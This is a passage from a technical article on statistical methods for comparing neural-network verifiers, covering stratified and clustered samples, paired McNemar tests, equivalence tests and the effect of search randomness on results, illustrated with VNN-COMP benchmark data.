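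*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* also chooses the radius separately for each image. It runs a baseline verifier at different radii and accepts the first one at which the baseline has to split the problem. The stated reason is that the new search order can only help when there is something to search. The reported speedups, with a median of about 2.2 for one variant, therefore apply to instances that need branching. On a random set of images, many of which need no branching, the median could be close to 1.

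### Sampling by runtime

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, new in VNN-COMP 2026, uses stratified selection, which means its proposer sorted the instances into groups, called strata, and drew a fixed number from each. The instances came from 60,000 that α,β-CROWN had attempted on six networks, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds. For each network, the proposer drew two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100, three that had taken 100 to 1,000, and three that had timed out, for a total of 60 instances across the six networks.

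Timeouts make up 5% of the 60,000 instances but 30% of the 60-instance benchmark. If α,β-CROWN repeated its original verdicts with the same cutoff, it would solve 42 of the 60 benchmark instances (70%), compared with 95% of the full set.

If the sizes of the strata are known, reweighting can correct for this. Let $W_h$ be the share of the full set in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_h$ the solved fraction among the $n_h$ instances drawn from it. Then

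$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \hat p_h, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

In this invented example, a reference verifier's runtimes define the strata for 10,000 images, and a new verifier attempts a sample of 100 of them.

| Reference runtime | Images in the full set | Images drawn | Solved by the new verifier | Images each draw stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 s | 8,500 | 20 | 20 | 425 |
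| 10 to 100 s | 600 | 20 | 18 | 30 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 300 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| timeout | 600 | 30 | 3 | 20 |

The new verifier solves 56 of the 100 images. The reweighted estimate is $0.85 \times 100\% + 0.06 \times 90\% + 0.03 \times 50\% + 0.06 \times 10\% = 92.5\%$. The raw 56% mostly reflects how many hard images the designer included.

The formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points, which is far too small. All 20 images in the first stratum were successes, so the estimated error for that stratum is zero, but as with a perfect score on 100 images, the actual error may not be. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 20 out of 20 is 83%, and using that value for the first stratum would reduce the overall fraction to 78%. One failure among those 20 images would lower the estimate by more than four points, whereas one more failure among the timeouts would lower it by 0.2 points.

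Reweighting the real benchmark is even less precise, because each network has only two instances from the fastest group. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. The calculation would also need the sizes of all four groups for each network, and the competition report lists only the timeouts. A designer who wanted a precise estimate would draw more instances from large groups and from groups with mixed results, but this benchmark is meant to measure progress on hard instances.

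The strata also depend on the runtimes of one verifier, α,β-CROWN. Reweighting remains valid for other verifiers, but comparing unweighted results may be unfair to α,β-CROWN. Suppose another verifier also fails on 5% of the 60,000 instances, but on entirely different ones, spread evenly over the first three groups. α,β-CROWN would solve 70% of the benchmark and the other verifier about 96%, even though both solve 95% of the full set. Real verifiers probably have many hard instances in common, so the actual bias should be smaller.

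Troxell and colleagues note that existing benchmarks describe difficulty by little more than runtime. They propose a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurements meant to separate different sources of hardness, such as loose bounds and complicated network behaviour around the image. Strata based on these measurements might depend less on which verifier the designer ran first.

### Correlated instances and the design effect

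A list of instances can also give less information than the same number of independent instances would. If a network is robust on an image at radius 5, it is also robust at radius 3, so the second result adds nothing. Instances that share an image, a network or a property tend to succeed or fail together, and statisticians call such a group a cluster.

Suppose each cluster has $m$ instances, and any two results in the same cluster have correlation $r$. With $v = p(1-p)$ as the variance of one result, the number of successes in a cluster has variance

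$$mv + m(m-1)rv = mv\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

Independent instances would give $mv$. The factor in brackets is the design effect. The standard error grows by its square root, and the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP has 45 instances. Its proposers drew three images at random for each of three networks and used each image at five radii, so there are only nine image-network pairs. If results within a pair have correlation $r = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ and the effective sample size is 15. If a verifier proved 27 of the 45 instances, the Wilson interval would run from 45% to 73% for independent instances, but from 36% to 80% with an effective sample size of 15.

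More radii would hardly help, because as $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by $r$, here $9/0.5 = 18$. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has much larger clusters. It starts from ten random MNIST images, drops those that a network misclassifies, and has between 255 and 283 instances for each of its three networks. At $r = 0.5$, each network's instances are equivalent to at most 20 independent ones. One CIFAR-10 network in the paper on search order has 173 instances from 53 images, equivalent to about 81 independent instances at the same $r$.

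The value 0.5 is an assumption, and the right value depends on what the researcher counts. Proofs at different radii should correlate strongly, because robustness at a large radius implies robustness at every smaller one. Solved instances may not correlate strongly, because a verifier might prove the small radii, find counterexamples at the large ones, and time out somewhere between. If it solved exactly four of the five radii for every pair, the total would not depend on which images the proposers drew, $r$ would be −0.25, and the design effect would be zero.

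It is better to estimate the clustering from the results themselves. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors, which one can write as

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\bar s$ is the overall fraction, and $c$ runs over the clusters. Suppose the nine traffic-sign pairs have 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 proofs, which add up to 27. The average is 3, the squared differences from it add up to 24, and the standard error is $\sqrt{24}/45 = 10.9$ points. The binomial formula gives 7.3. The results imply a design effect of 2.2 and an $r$ of about 0.3. With only nine clusters, this estimate is itself rough and tends to be too low, so an interval should use a multiplier of about 2.3 instead of 1.96.

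In Miller's data from language-model tests, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. That corresponds to an $r$ of roughly 0.54 and an effective sample size of about 1,000. On another reading test the ratio was 1.10. These figures do not apply to verification, but they show that correlation can be strong in practice and varies a lot between tests.

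The instances in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, fall into overlapping clusters, by property and by network. Four of its ten properties each apply to all 45 networks, which gives 180 instances, and the other six apply to one network each. So 97% of the instances come from four properties, and most networks appear four times. If we treated the properties as a sample from a wider set and assumed $r = 0.5$ between networks, the 180 instances would give about as much information as eight independent ones. But nobody drew the four properties at random, so it is unclear what wider set they would represent.

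### Does a fixed list need an interval?

Some would object that a benchmark such as ACAS Xu is a fixed list and needs no statistical inference. Its 45 networks make up one collision-avoidance system, so checking a property on all of them checks it for the whole system. The objection also applies to instances that proposers select for variety or difficulty. An interval for such a list assumes a random draw that never took place, and could give a false impression of rigour. In a competition, everyone also agrees on the list in advance, and whoever does best on it wins.

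Against this view, *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, observes that "we almost never care about those particular items" and expect the score to generalise. The competition organisers also describe a goal that extends beyond the list, an objective comparison of methods in terms of scalability and speed. Miller assumes that test questions come from an infinite, unseen population. This simplifies the mathematics, but a defender of the fixed list can reply that the population is imaginary.

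NIST lets evaluators choose whether to treat a benchmark as a fixed list of questions or as a sample from a larger set, and they should state their choice. The standard formula gives intervals that are too wide for a fixed list, because it includes uncertainty from sampling the questions. If a verifier always returns the same verdicts, the correct interval for a fixed list has zero width.

Both arguments are right, but about different claims. For a claim about other instances, an interval is meaningful if the proposers used a random step to make the list, as they did for the traffic signs and the filtered CIFAR-100 images. Repeating that step could produce a different list, and the interval describes how much the result would vary. It applies to the population the procedure draws from, such as correctly classified images that CROWN cannot verify. ACAS Xu has no random step, so a claim that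 goes beyond its list needs an argument about why other problems would be similar, and a binomial interval cannot replace that argument.

### Many papers, the same images

Even a random sample becomes less trustworthy when researchers keep tuning their methods on it, because the formulas assume the method was fixed before anyone looked at the images. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that are all equally good, with a true certified fraction of 60%, and reports the best result on 100 images. If the settings' errors were independent, that result would be about nine points too high on average. Their errors are correlated, however, because all settings use the same images. With a correlation of 0.8, the average excess is about four points on 100 images and about 0.4 points on 10,000. The same bias can arise across a field if many teams use the same 100 images and publish only when they beat the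 previous best.

Tuning on the test set is common in certified training, according to Kaulen and colleagues. They tuned several training methods for CIFAR-10 once on the test set and once on a separate validation set, made up of 20% of the training images, and evaluated both on the test set. For every method, the best available trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and certified fraction were worse when tuning used the validation set. The researchers conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. If the validation images were unavailable for training, some of the gap could instead be due to those networks having less data to learn from.

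Some teams adjust their verifier's settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different solving approach depending on the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial safeguard: participants had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This prevents tuning on the exact instances, provided that they are new, but teams can still tune to the same networks and the same kind of property, and many benchmarks return from year to year. The 2026 organisers list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

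## Comparing two verifiers on the same instances

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 instances (Wilson interval 73.9% to 85.0%) and NeuralSAT solved 137 (61.8% to 74.5%). The intervals overlap slightly, but they don't take into account that both verifiers attempted the same instances. α,β-CROWN solved every instance that NeuralSAT solved, plus 23 more. If the two verifiers were equally good, all 23 of those instances would be solved by the same verifier only about once in four million times.

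### Why overlapping intervals mislead

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if, with two equally good verifiers, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than 5% of repeated samples. Requiring that the two 95% intervals not overlap is a stricter test, even when the verifiers ran on separate random samples. The variances of independent estimates add, so if each percentage has standard error $s$, their difference has standard error $\sqrt2\,s \approx 1.41s$. A gap of $1.96 \times 1.41s \approx 2.8s$ is therefore significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches $2 \times 1.96s \approx 3.9s$.

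For example, the intervals for 60 and 75 successes out of 100 are 50.2% to 69.1% and 65.7% to 82.5%. They overlap, but the difference between the two success rates is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists judged such a pair equivalent. Intervals that do not overlap, however, do indicate a difference.

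When both verifiers run on the same instances, they also share the luck of the draw. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, both percentages go up and the gap between them hardly changes. Each separate interval has to allow for an easy or a hard sample, but an interval for the difference mostly does not. Miller expresses this through the covariance of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

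The covariance is positive if the two verifiers tend to find the same instances hard, as they usually do. Accounting for it takes no extra computing time, but it requires both verifiers' verdicts on each instance, so an author who copies a competitor's percentage from an earlier paper cannot do it.

### The paired standard error

With two verifiers A and B, every instance falls into one of four groups:

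| | B solves it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **A does not** | $c$ | $d$ |

The $b + c$ instances that exactly one verifier solves are the discordant pairs. The other instances add equally to both totals, so the difference between the solved fractions is $(b-c)/n$.

To find its standard error, give each instance a score of 1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is $(b-c)/n$. Squaring turns every −1 into 1, so the mean squared score is $(b+c)/n$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and dividing by $n$ and taking the root gives

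$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose A solves 63 of 100 instances and B solves 60. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37/100 + 0.60 \times 0.40/100}$, or 6.9 percentage points. The paired standard error depends on how the same totals came about:

| Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | Paired standard error |
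|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 0 | 37 | 1.7 points |
| 55 | 8 | 5 | 32 | 3.6 points |
| 38 | 25 | 22 | 15 | 6.8 points |

In the last row, the overlap is about what two unrelated verifiers would produce by chance, so pairing reduces the standard error by almost nothing. In the first row, the standard error is a quarter of what it would be if the two results were treated as independent. For a chart comparing two methods, *Confidence intervals for two sample means* recommends showing the interval for the difference when readers want to know the difference. If the instances come in clusters, the differences need a clustered standard error, for which Miller also gives a formula.

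### McNemar's exact test

With only three discordant pairs, a normal approximation is unreliable. McNemar's test, published by Quinn McNemar in 1947, has an exact version that avoids it. The test supposes that the two verifiers would solve the same share of all instances in the population. A discordant instance is then equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that $b + c$ tosses give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction:

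$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, as it does when $b = c$, the p-value is 1.

If $b = 8$ and $c = 2$, the comparison is with ten fair coin tosses, which have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Eight or more heads occur in $45 + 10 + 1 = 56$ of them. Doubling this to include the opposite direction gives a p-value of $112/1024$, or 0.11, so a lead of six instances is not significant here. With $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, the p-value is 0.039.

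The formula does not include the number of instances $n$, so a split of 10 to 2 gives the same p-value on 100 instances as on 10,000, although the difference between the verifiers is 8 percentage points in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

For large counts, many programs compare $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ with 3.84, the 5% limit of a chi-squared distribution. Chandrahas's *evalci* switches to the exact formula below 25 discordant pairs, where this approximation can mislead. For example, a 4–0 split gives a statistic of 4, which would count as significant, but four fair coin tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time. The paired standard error can mislead in the same way, since it puts a 4–0 split on 100 instances 2.04 standard errors from zero, above the 5% limit of 1.96.

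The exact test errs in the other direction, often rejecting equality in far fewer than 5% of samples when the verifiers are equally good, because the counts are whole numbers. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The exact and mid-p tests can disagree in small samples, so an author should choose between them before seeing the results.

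### The six-instance floor

If $c = 0$, the sum in the exact test has a single term and the p-value is

$$p = 2\left(\frac12\right)^b$$

This gives a p-value of 0.25 for three instances, 0.125 for four, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. A verifier that solves every instance the other solves must therefore solve at least six more to reach significance at the 5% level.

If $c$ is larger, a lead of the same size is weaker evidence. One can picture the discordant instances as a random walk that takes a step forward for each win by A and a step back for each win by B. The p-value is the probability of ending at least $b-c$ steps from the start. A longer walk spreads out further, so ending five steps away after 15 steps is less surprising than after five. Hence a net lead of five instances or fewer never reaches 5% in the exact test, whatever the overlap and however long the list. (With the mid-p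 test, the p-value for $c = 0$ is half as large, and the floor is five instances instead of six.)

The required lead grows with the number of discordant pairs:

| Discordant pairs | Smallest significant split | Net lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 16 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 22 |

The three overlaps in the earlier table give p-values of 0.25, 0.58 and 0.77 for 63 against 60. None is close to 0.05, although the first overlap gives a much smaller standard error.

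The floor matters most on short benchmarks. On the VGGNet-16 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances and Vibecheck solved 16. This gap of 11 percentage points has a p-value of 0.5. Even a lead of five instances, or 28 points, would not be statistically significant here.

### Bounds from published totals

If a paper reports only totals, readers can calculate $b - c$ but not $b$ and $c$ separately. They can still bound the p-value. It is lowest when $c = 0$, meaning the weaker verifier solved nothing that the stronger one missed. It is highest when $c$ is as large as possible, which is the smaller of the number of instances the stronger verifier left unsolved and the number the weaker one solved.

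On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 160 instances and left 40 unsolved, while Vibecheck solved 158. The instances that only one of the two solved must therefore split between 2 to 0 and 42 to 40 in α,β-CROWN's favor, which puts the p-value between 0.5 and 0.91. NeuralSAT solved 137, so its split with α,β-CROWN is between 23 to 0 and 63 to 40, and the p-value is at most 0.03. The totals alone therefore show that α,β-CROWN's lead is significant over NeuralSAT but not over Vibecheck.

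The next table does the same for several pairs from the results of Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN is the first verifier in each pair.

| Benchmark and rival | Solved | Gap | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Vibecheck | 160 and 158 of 200 | 1.0 points | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT | 160 and 137 of 200 | 11.5 points | 0.0000002 | 0.03 |
| Challenging Certified Training, Vibecheck | 38 and 33 of 60 | 8.3 points | 0.06 | 0.57 |
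| Vision transformers, Vibecheck | 123 and 111 of 200 | 6.0 points | 0.0005 | 0.39 |
| SoundnessBench, Vibecheck | 59 and 53 of 60 | 10.0 points | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sentence classification, PyRAT | 1,080 and 1,047 of 1,080 | 3.1 points | 0.0000000002 | 0.0000000002 |

The size of a gap in percentage points is a poor guide to its statistical significance. The 8.3-point gap on Challenging Certified Training is only five instances, so it cannot be significant at the 5% level, however much the sets of instances solved by the two verifiers overlap. The 3.1-point gap on sentence classification is very strong evidence of a difference if the instances are independent. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in that benchmark, so $c$ must be 0 and the totals determine the p-value exactly.

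For the vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the totals don't show whether the difference is significant. A lead of 12 instances could be a split of 12 to 0, which would be highly significant, or 89 to 77, which would not be significant. On SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, significance depends on the only one of the 60 instances that α,β-CROWN failed on. If Vibecheck solved it, the split is 7 to 1 and the p-value is 0.07; otherwise, the split is 6 to 0 and the p-value is 0.03.

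These bounds allow any overlap, including overlaps that are unlikely in practice. Chandrahas, who also had only totals, instead treated each pair of language models as independent. This is cautious if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, because a paired test would then have detected more differences.

### What the per-instance results add

The competition publishes each verifier's runtime on each instance, so the instances that only one of two verifiers solved can be counted rather than bounded. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved every instance that any entrant solved. It solved 2 that Vibecheck did not (p = 0.5) and 23 that NeuralSAT did not (p = 0.0000002).

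On Challenging Certified Training, the results for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck are:

| | Vibecheck solves it | Vibecheck does not |
|---|---|---|
| **α,β-CROWN solves it** | 32 | 6 |
| **α,β-CROWN does not** | 1 | 21 |

One verifier solves six instances that the other doesn't, and the other solves one that the first doesn't. For this split, the exact p-value is 0.125 and the mid-p value is 0.07. The paired standard error of the difference is 4.3 percentage points, about half the 8.9 points for independent samples, but the lead is still too small to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

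Five of α,β-CROWN's six wins were proofs. The sixth was a counterexample that SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that does not branch, found in under three seconds. Vibecheck's only win was a counterexample that every other entrant missed. With only seven discordant instances, one more or one fewer lucky attack would change the p-value considerably.

McNemar's test accounts only for random variation in which instances were sampled. The proposer used α,β-CROWN's runtimes to choose the instances, which may have made the gap smaller than it would be on randomly chosen images, and the test cannot correct for this.

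The test also assumes that instances are independent. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 instances and Vibecheck solved 22, and these totals imply a p-value of at most 0.02. But the 45 instances are nine combinations of image and network, each tested at five radii, so all 14 extra instances could come from three combinations. Counting each combination once, three wins out of three would give a p-value of 0.25.

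### A larger example from program verification

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) use exact McNemar tests in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, a study in a related field. They asked language models to write proofs that ordinary software is correct, and checked the proofs with a program called Verus. The benchmark has 849 tasks from eight software projects. Several models attempted every task twice, once with a general coding agent and once with an agent specialised in Verus proofs.

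| Model | Solved only with the general agent | Solved only with the specialised agent | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45 | 250 | $1.3 \times 10^{-35}$ |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 137 | 0.00033 |
| Sonnet 4 | 108 | 55 | 0.00004 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 142 | 28 | $1.5 \times 10^{-19}$ |

The specialised agent helped the first two models and hurt the other two. For GPT-5, the success rates were 50% and 56%, with 95% intervals of about ±3.4 and ±3.3 points. These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 6.4 points with a standard error of 1.7, giving an interval of 3.0 to 9.8 points.

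The results for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 also show why the number of discordant pairs matters. The net differences are almost the same, at 54 and 53 tasks, but GPT-5 had 220 discordant tasks and Sonnet 4 had 163, so the p-value for Sonnet 4 is about eight times smaller.

Some of these discordant tasks are probably due to luck, because each configuration ran only once per task. When Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini with the specialised agent three times on 100 tasks, the success rates were 41%, 39% and 39%, but the three runs together solved 56%, so the second and third runs solved 15 tasks that the first missed. This luck produces discordant pairs in both directions, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The test is still valid for comparing average success rates if the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same software project may not be.

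### When a small gain is real

On a large enough sample, even a difference of one percentage point can be significant. Suppose two verifiers run on the same 10,000 images, and 150 images are solved only by the first and 50 only by the second. The first verifier's lead of 100 images is then about seven standard errors. A lead of that size stays significant until the verifiers disagree on roughly 2,550 images, about a quarter of the total. If the same two totals came from separate samples of 10,000 images, with solved fractions near 60%, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 percentage points and the lead would not be significant.

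A single instance can also be enough if one method provably dominates the other, meaning that it solves everything the other solves. Suppose a developer adds a branching stage to a program like SuperSimple. If the new stage starts only after the old program has given up, and the old stages keep the time they had, the new version cannot lose an instance, apart from effects of randomness or machine speed, so we know that $c = 0$ before running anything. One extra solved instance then proves that the new version is better on this list. McNemar's test still gives a p-value of 1, but it tests whether wins in the two directions are equally likely and doesn't account for the fact that the old version cannot win.

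One extra instance out of 100 random ones gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for how often the new stage would help on other inputs. The gain is real, but it could be negligible or larger than many published improvements.

A proof that one method's bounds are never looser than another's does not guarantee dominance. Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute, so the verifier gets through fewer subproblems before the cutoff and may time out on instances that the looser method solves. An observed $c = 0$ does not prove dominance either. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved every instance that Vibecheck solved, but on TinyImageNet it solved 177 instances and Vibecheck 178, so Vibecheck must have solved at least one that α,β-CROWN did not.

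### No evidence of a difference and evidence of equality

A large p-value does not show that two verifiers are equally good, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Supporting a claim of equality requires an equivalence test, which assumes that the verifiers differ by a relevant amount unless the data show otherwise.

An equivalence test requires a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Someone who wants to switch to a faster verifier might accept a change of up to five percentage points in the solved fraction. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that verifier A is better by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that verifier B is. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that the verifiers are equivalent within that margin. This usually amounts to checking that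 a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% error rate.

The counts for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on CIFAR-100 are so small that exact limits are safer. α,β-CROWN alone solved 2 of 200 instances, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share that only it solves is 3.1%. Vibecheck alone solved none, which gives an upper limit of 1.5%. The true difference is therefore unlikely to exceed 3.1 points in α,β-CROWN's favour or 1.5 points in Vibecheck's. The data support equivalence within five points, but not within two. This result applies only to the filtered population that the benchmark draws from.

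On Challenging Certified Training, the exact McNemar test gives a lower p-value, 0.125, and the evidence for equality is much weaker. The approximate 90% interval for the difference runs from 1 to 15 points in α,β-CROWN's favour. Sixty instances are too few for the McNemar test to establish a difference or for an equivalence test with a five-point margin to establish equivalence.

On the benchmark about the lifetime of aircraft components, seven verifiers solved all 62 instances. For any two of them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of instances that only one would solve is $1 - 0.05^{1/62}$, or 4.7%. If the 62 instances were independent random draws, this result would show that the two verifiers' solve rates differ by less than five percentage points, but it would not rule out a difference of three or four.

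## How randomness in the search changes results between runs

The tests above compare one run of each verifier. A verifier run twice on the same instance usually returns the same verdict, but on some instances it finds a proof in one run and times out in the next. This variation alone can produce a lead of two or three instances.

### Where chance enters

Verifiers often start by attacking the network, because a successful attack settles the instance within seconds. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), begins at a random image within the allowed radius and changes it in small steps that lower the margin. It tends to end at a low point near its start, which may or may not be a counterexample, so programs try several random starts. If each start succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $R$ starts succeeds with probability

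$$1-(1-q)^R$$

If each random start independently finds a counterexample with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of ten starts finds one is $1-(1-q)^{10}$. This is 99.9% for $q = 0.5$ but only about 10% for $q = 0.01$. According to Troxell and colleagues, PGD often exposes non-robust instances quickly, so chance should matter little for many of them.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built instances whose counterexamples PGD usually misses. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs by a narrow margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 PGD starts and with AutoAttack, a second set of attacks, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither found. If 1,000 independent starts all fail, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on $q$ is 0.37%, so a verifier that tries 50 such starts would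 succeed at most about 17% of the time. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested missed most of these counterexamples. The competition's version of the benchmark is no longer hard for the best program, α,β-CROWN, which failed on only one instance in 2026.

Other programs use random sampling more widely. ACT, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, includes fuzzing, which tries many random mutations of an input. *FocusBranch* describes a verifier that samples subproblems at random to estimate which way of splitting will be fastest.

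Chance can affect a proof even if the program never draws a random number. At each split, the verifier scores the candidate neurons and picks the highest-scoring one. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, explain that such scores often tie, and that programs then commonly take the first candidate in their list. Reordering the variables can therefore change the search, as can a rounding error that creates or breaks a tie. If several processor cores share the work, the order in which they finish depends on what else the computer is doing, and that order can also affect later splits.

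Some verifiers pass part of the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided neuron becomes a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks, and on certain benchmarks it needs a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver. Gurobi's developer tells users that changing the random seed is enough to change the solver's performance.

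Results can differ between runs partly because the solver first drops the whole-number requirement, and the easier problem can have many equally good solutions. These all give the same bound, but the one the solver happens to reach influences how it branches afterwards, as *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) explains. The effect on a verifier depends on how often it calls the solver. FocusBranch called it for 206 of the 2,799 instances it verified, or 7%.

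### One instance through several runs

Suppose a network is robust on an image and the verifier has a cutoff of 100 seconds. The attack fails, the first bound is inconclusive, and the verifier must split first on one of two neurons, A or B, which have almost the same score. If it starts with A, every path through the search tree ends in a proof after ten splits. If it starts with B, every path takes 13. A tree in which every path has $d$ splits contains $2^{d+1}-1$ subproblems, so there are 2,047 for A and 16,383 for B. At 100 subproblems per second, the search that starts with A verifies the image in about 20 seconds, while the one that starts with B would need about 164 and reaches the cutoff with the image unresolved.

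Real search trees are less regular, but their sizes can vary just as much. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) reports five runs of the solver SCIP on the same integer programming problem. Each run used a different seed to reorder the constraints, which leaves the problem mathematically unchanged. The last two columns add two possible cutoffs.

| Seed | Runtime | Subproblems | Solved within 30 s | Solved within 60 s |
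|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 s | 4,154 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 56.1 s | 14,446 | no | yes |
| 3 | 22.0 s | 6,033 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 99.5 s | 18,032 | no | no |
| 5 | 30.6 s | 4,418 | no | yes |

With a cutoff of 100 seconds, every run succeeds, so the solved count does not reflect the differences in runtime. At 60 seconds, four runs succeed, and at 30 seconds, only two do.

### From runtimes to verdicts

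If $T_i$ is the runtime on instance $i$ and $C$ the cutoff, the probability of solving the instance in a given run is

$$p_i = P(T_i \le C)$$

For most instances, $p_i$ is close to 0 or 1. The number in between depends on how much an instance's runtime varies between runs. Suppose the logarithm of the runtime is normally distributed and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.1. With a cutoff of 100 seconds, only instances with a median runtime between about 83 and 121 seconds have a $p_i$ between 2% and 98%. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, the range is 25 to 400 seconds.

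Some searches vary far more than that. Researchers have studied this in SAT solvers, which look for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, since the 1990s, when Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues described heavy-tailed runtimes. A runtime distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of still running after time $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. A run that has already taken unusually long may therefore need far longer to finish. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) notes that restarting the search effectively removes the tail, and that most leading SAT solvers use restarts.

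Similar variation occurs in integer programming. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, with a limit of four hours per run. Results were stable on many problems but varied greatly on a minority. On one problem, most runs finished in well under a minute, while 11 reached the four-hour limit. Ten independent one-minute attempts at that problem would all fail less than once in a thousand times, whereas a single four-hour attempt fails about one time in nine. Lodi and Tramontani describe an earlier experiment in which SCIP solved 100 reordered versions of each of 67 problems. The slowest run took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest, depending on the problem.

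These results probably apply in part to verifiers. Verifiers and integer solvers use branch and bound in much the same way, so a different early split can lead to a very different tree. But an integer solver looks for the best solution, and finding a good one early lets it discard many subproblems. A robustness proof has to cover every subproblem, so the order the verifier visits them in should matter less than the choice of splits. Order matters much more if the property is false, because the search stops at the first counterexample. The factors of several hundred from integer programming are therefore not a reliable estimate of how much verifier results vary between runs.

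### How much the solved count varies

On a fixed list of $n$ instances, the number solved in one run is a sum of $n$ yes-or-no results. If chance affects each instance independently, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{solved}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Instances that the verifier always or never solves add no variance to the solved count. Suppose it always solves 56 of 100 instances, never solves 36, and solves each of the remaining eight half the time. The solved count then has a mean of 60, a variance of $8 \times 0.25 = 2$, and a standard deviation of 1.4 instances. The difference between two runs has twice the variance, 4, and a standard deviation of 2. Two runs of the same verifier would differ by three or more instances about one time in five.

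If the claim is only about this fixed list, the total standard error is 1.4 instances. For a claim about new inputs, the binomial formula gives a variance of $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 24$, of which 2 comes from the search and 22 from the choice of instances. If each randomly drawn instance was run once, adding the run-to-run variance to this figure would count it twice.

The formula gives too small a standard deviation if something affects many instances at once, such as another job that slows the computer down for an hour. If the eight uncertain instances always succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation would be 4 instead of 1.4. McNemar's test can also be misleading in this case, because it treats discordant pairs as independent evidence, and a slow hour during one verifier's run produces discordant pairs that all favour the other verifier.

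### Repeated runs of verifiers

No systematic study seems to have run several leading verifiers many times on the same large set of instances. The published evidence comes mainly from two small experiments.

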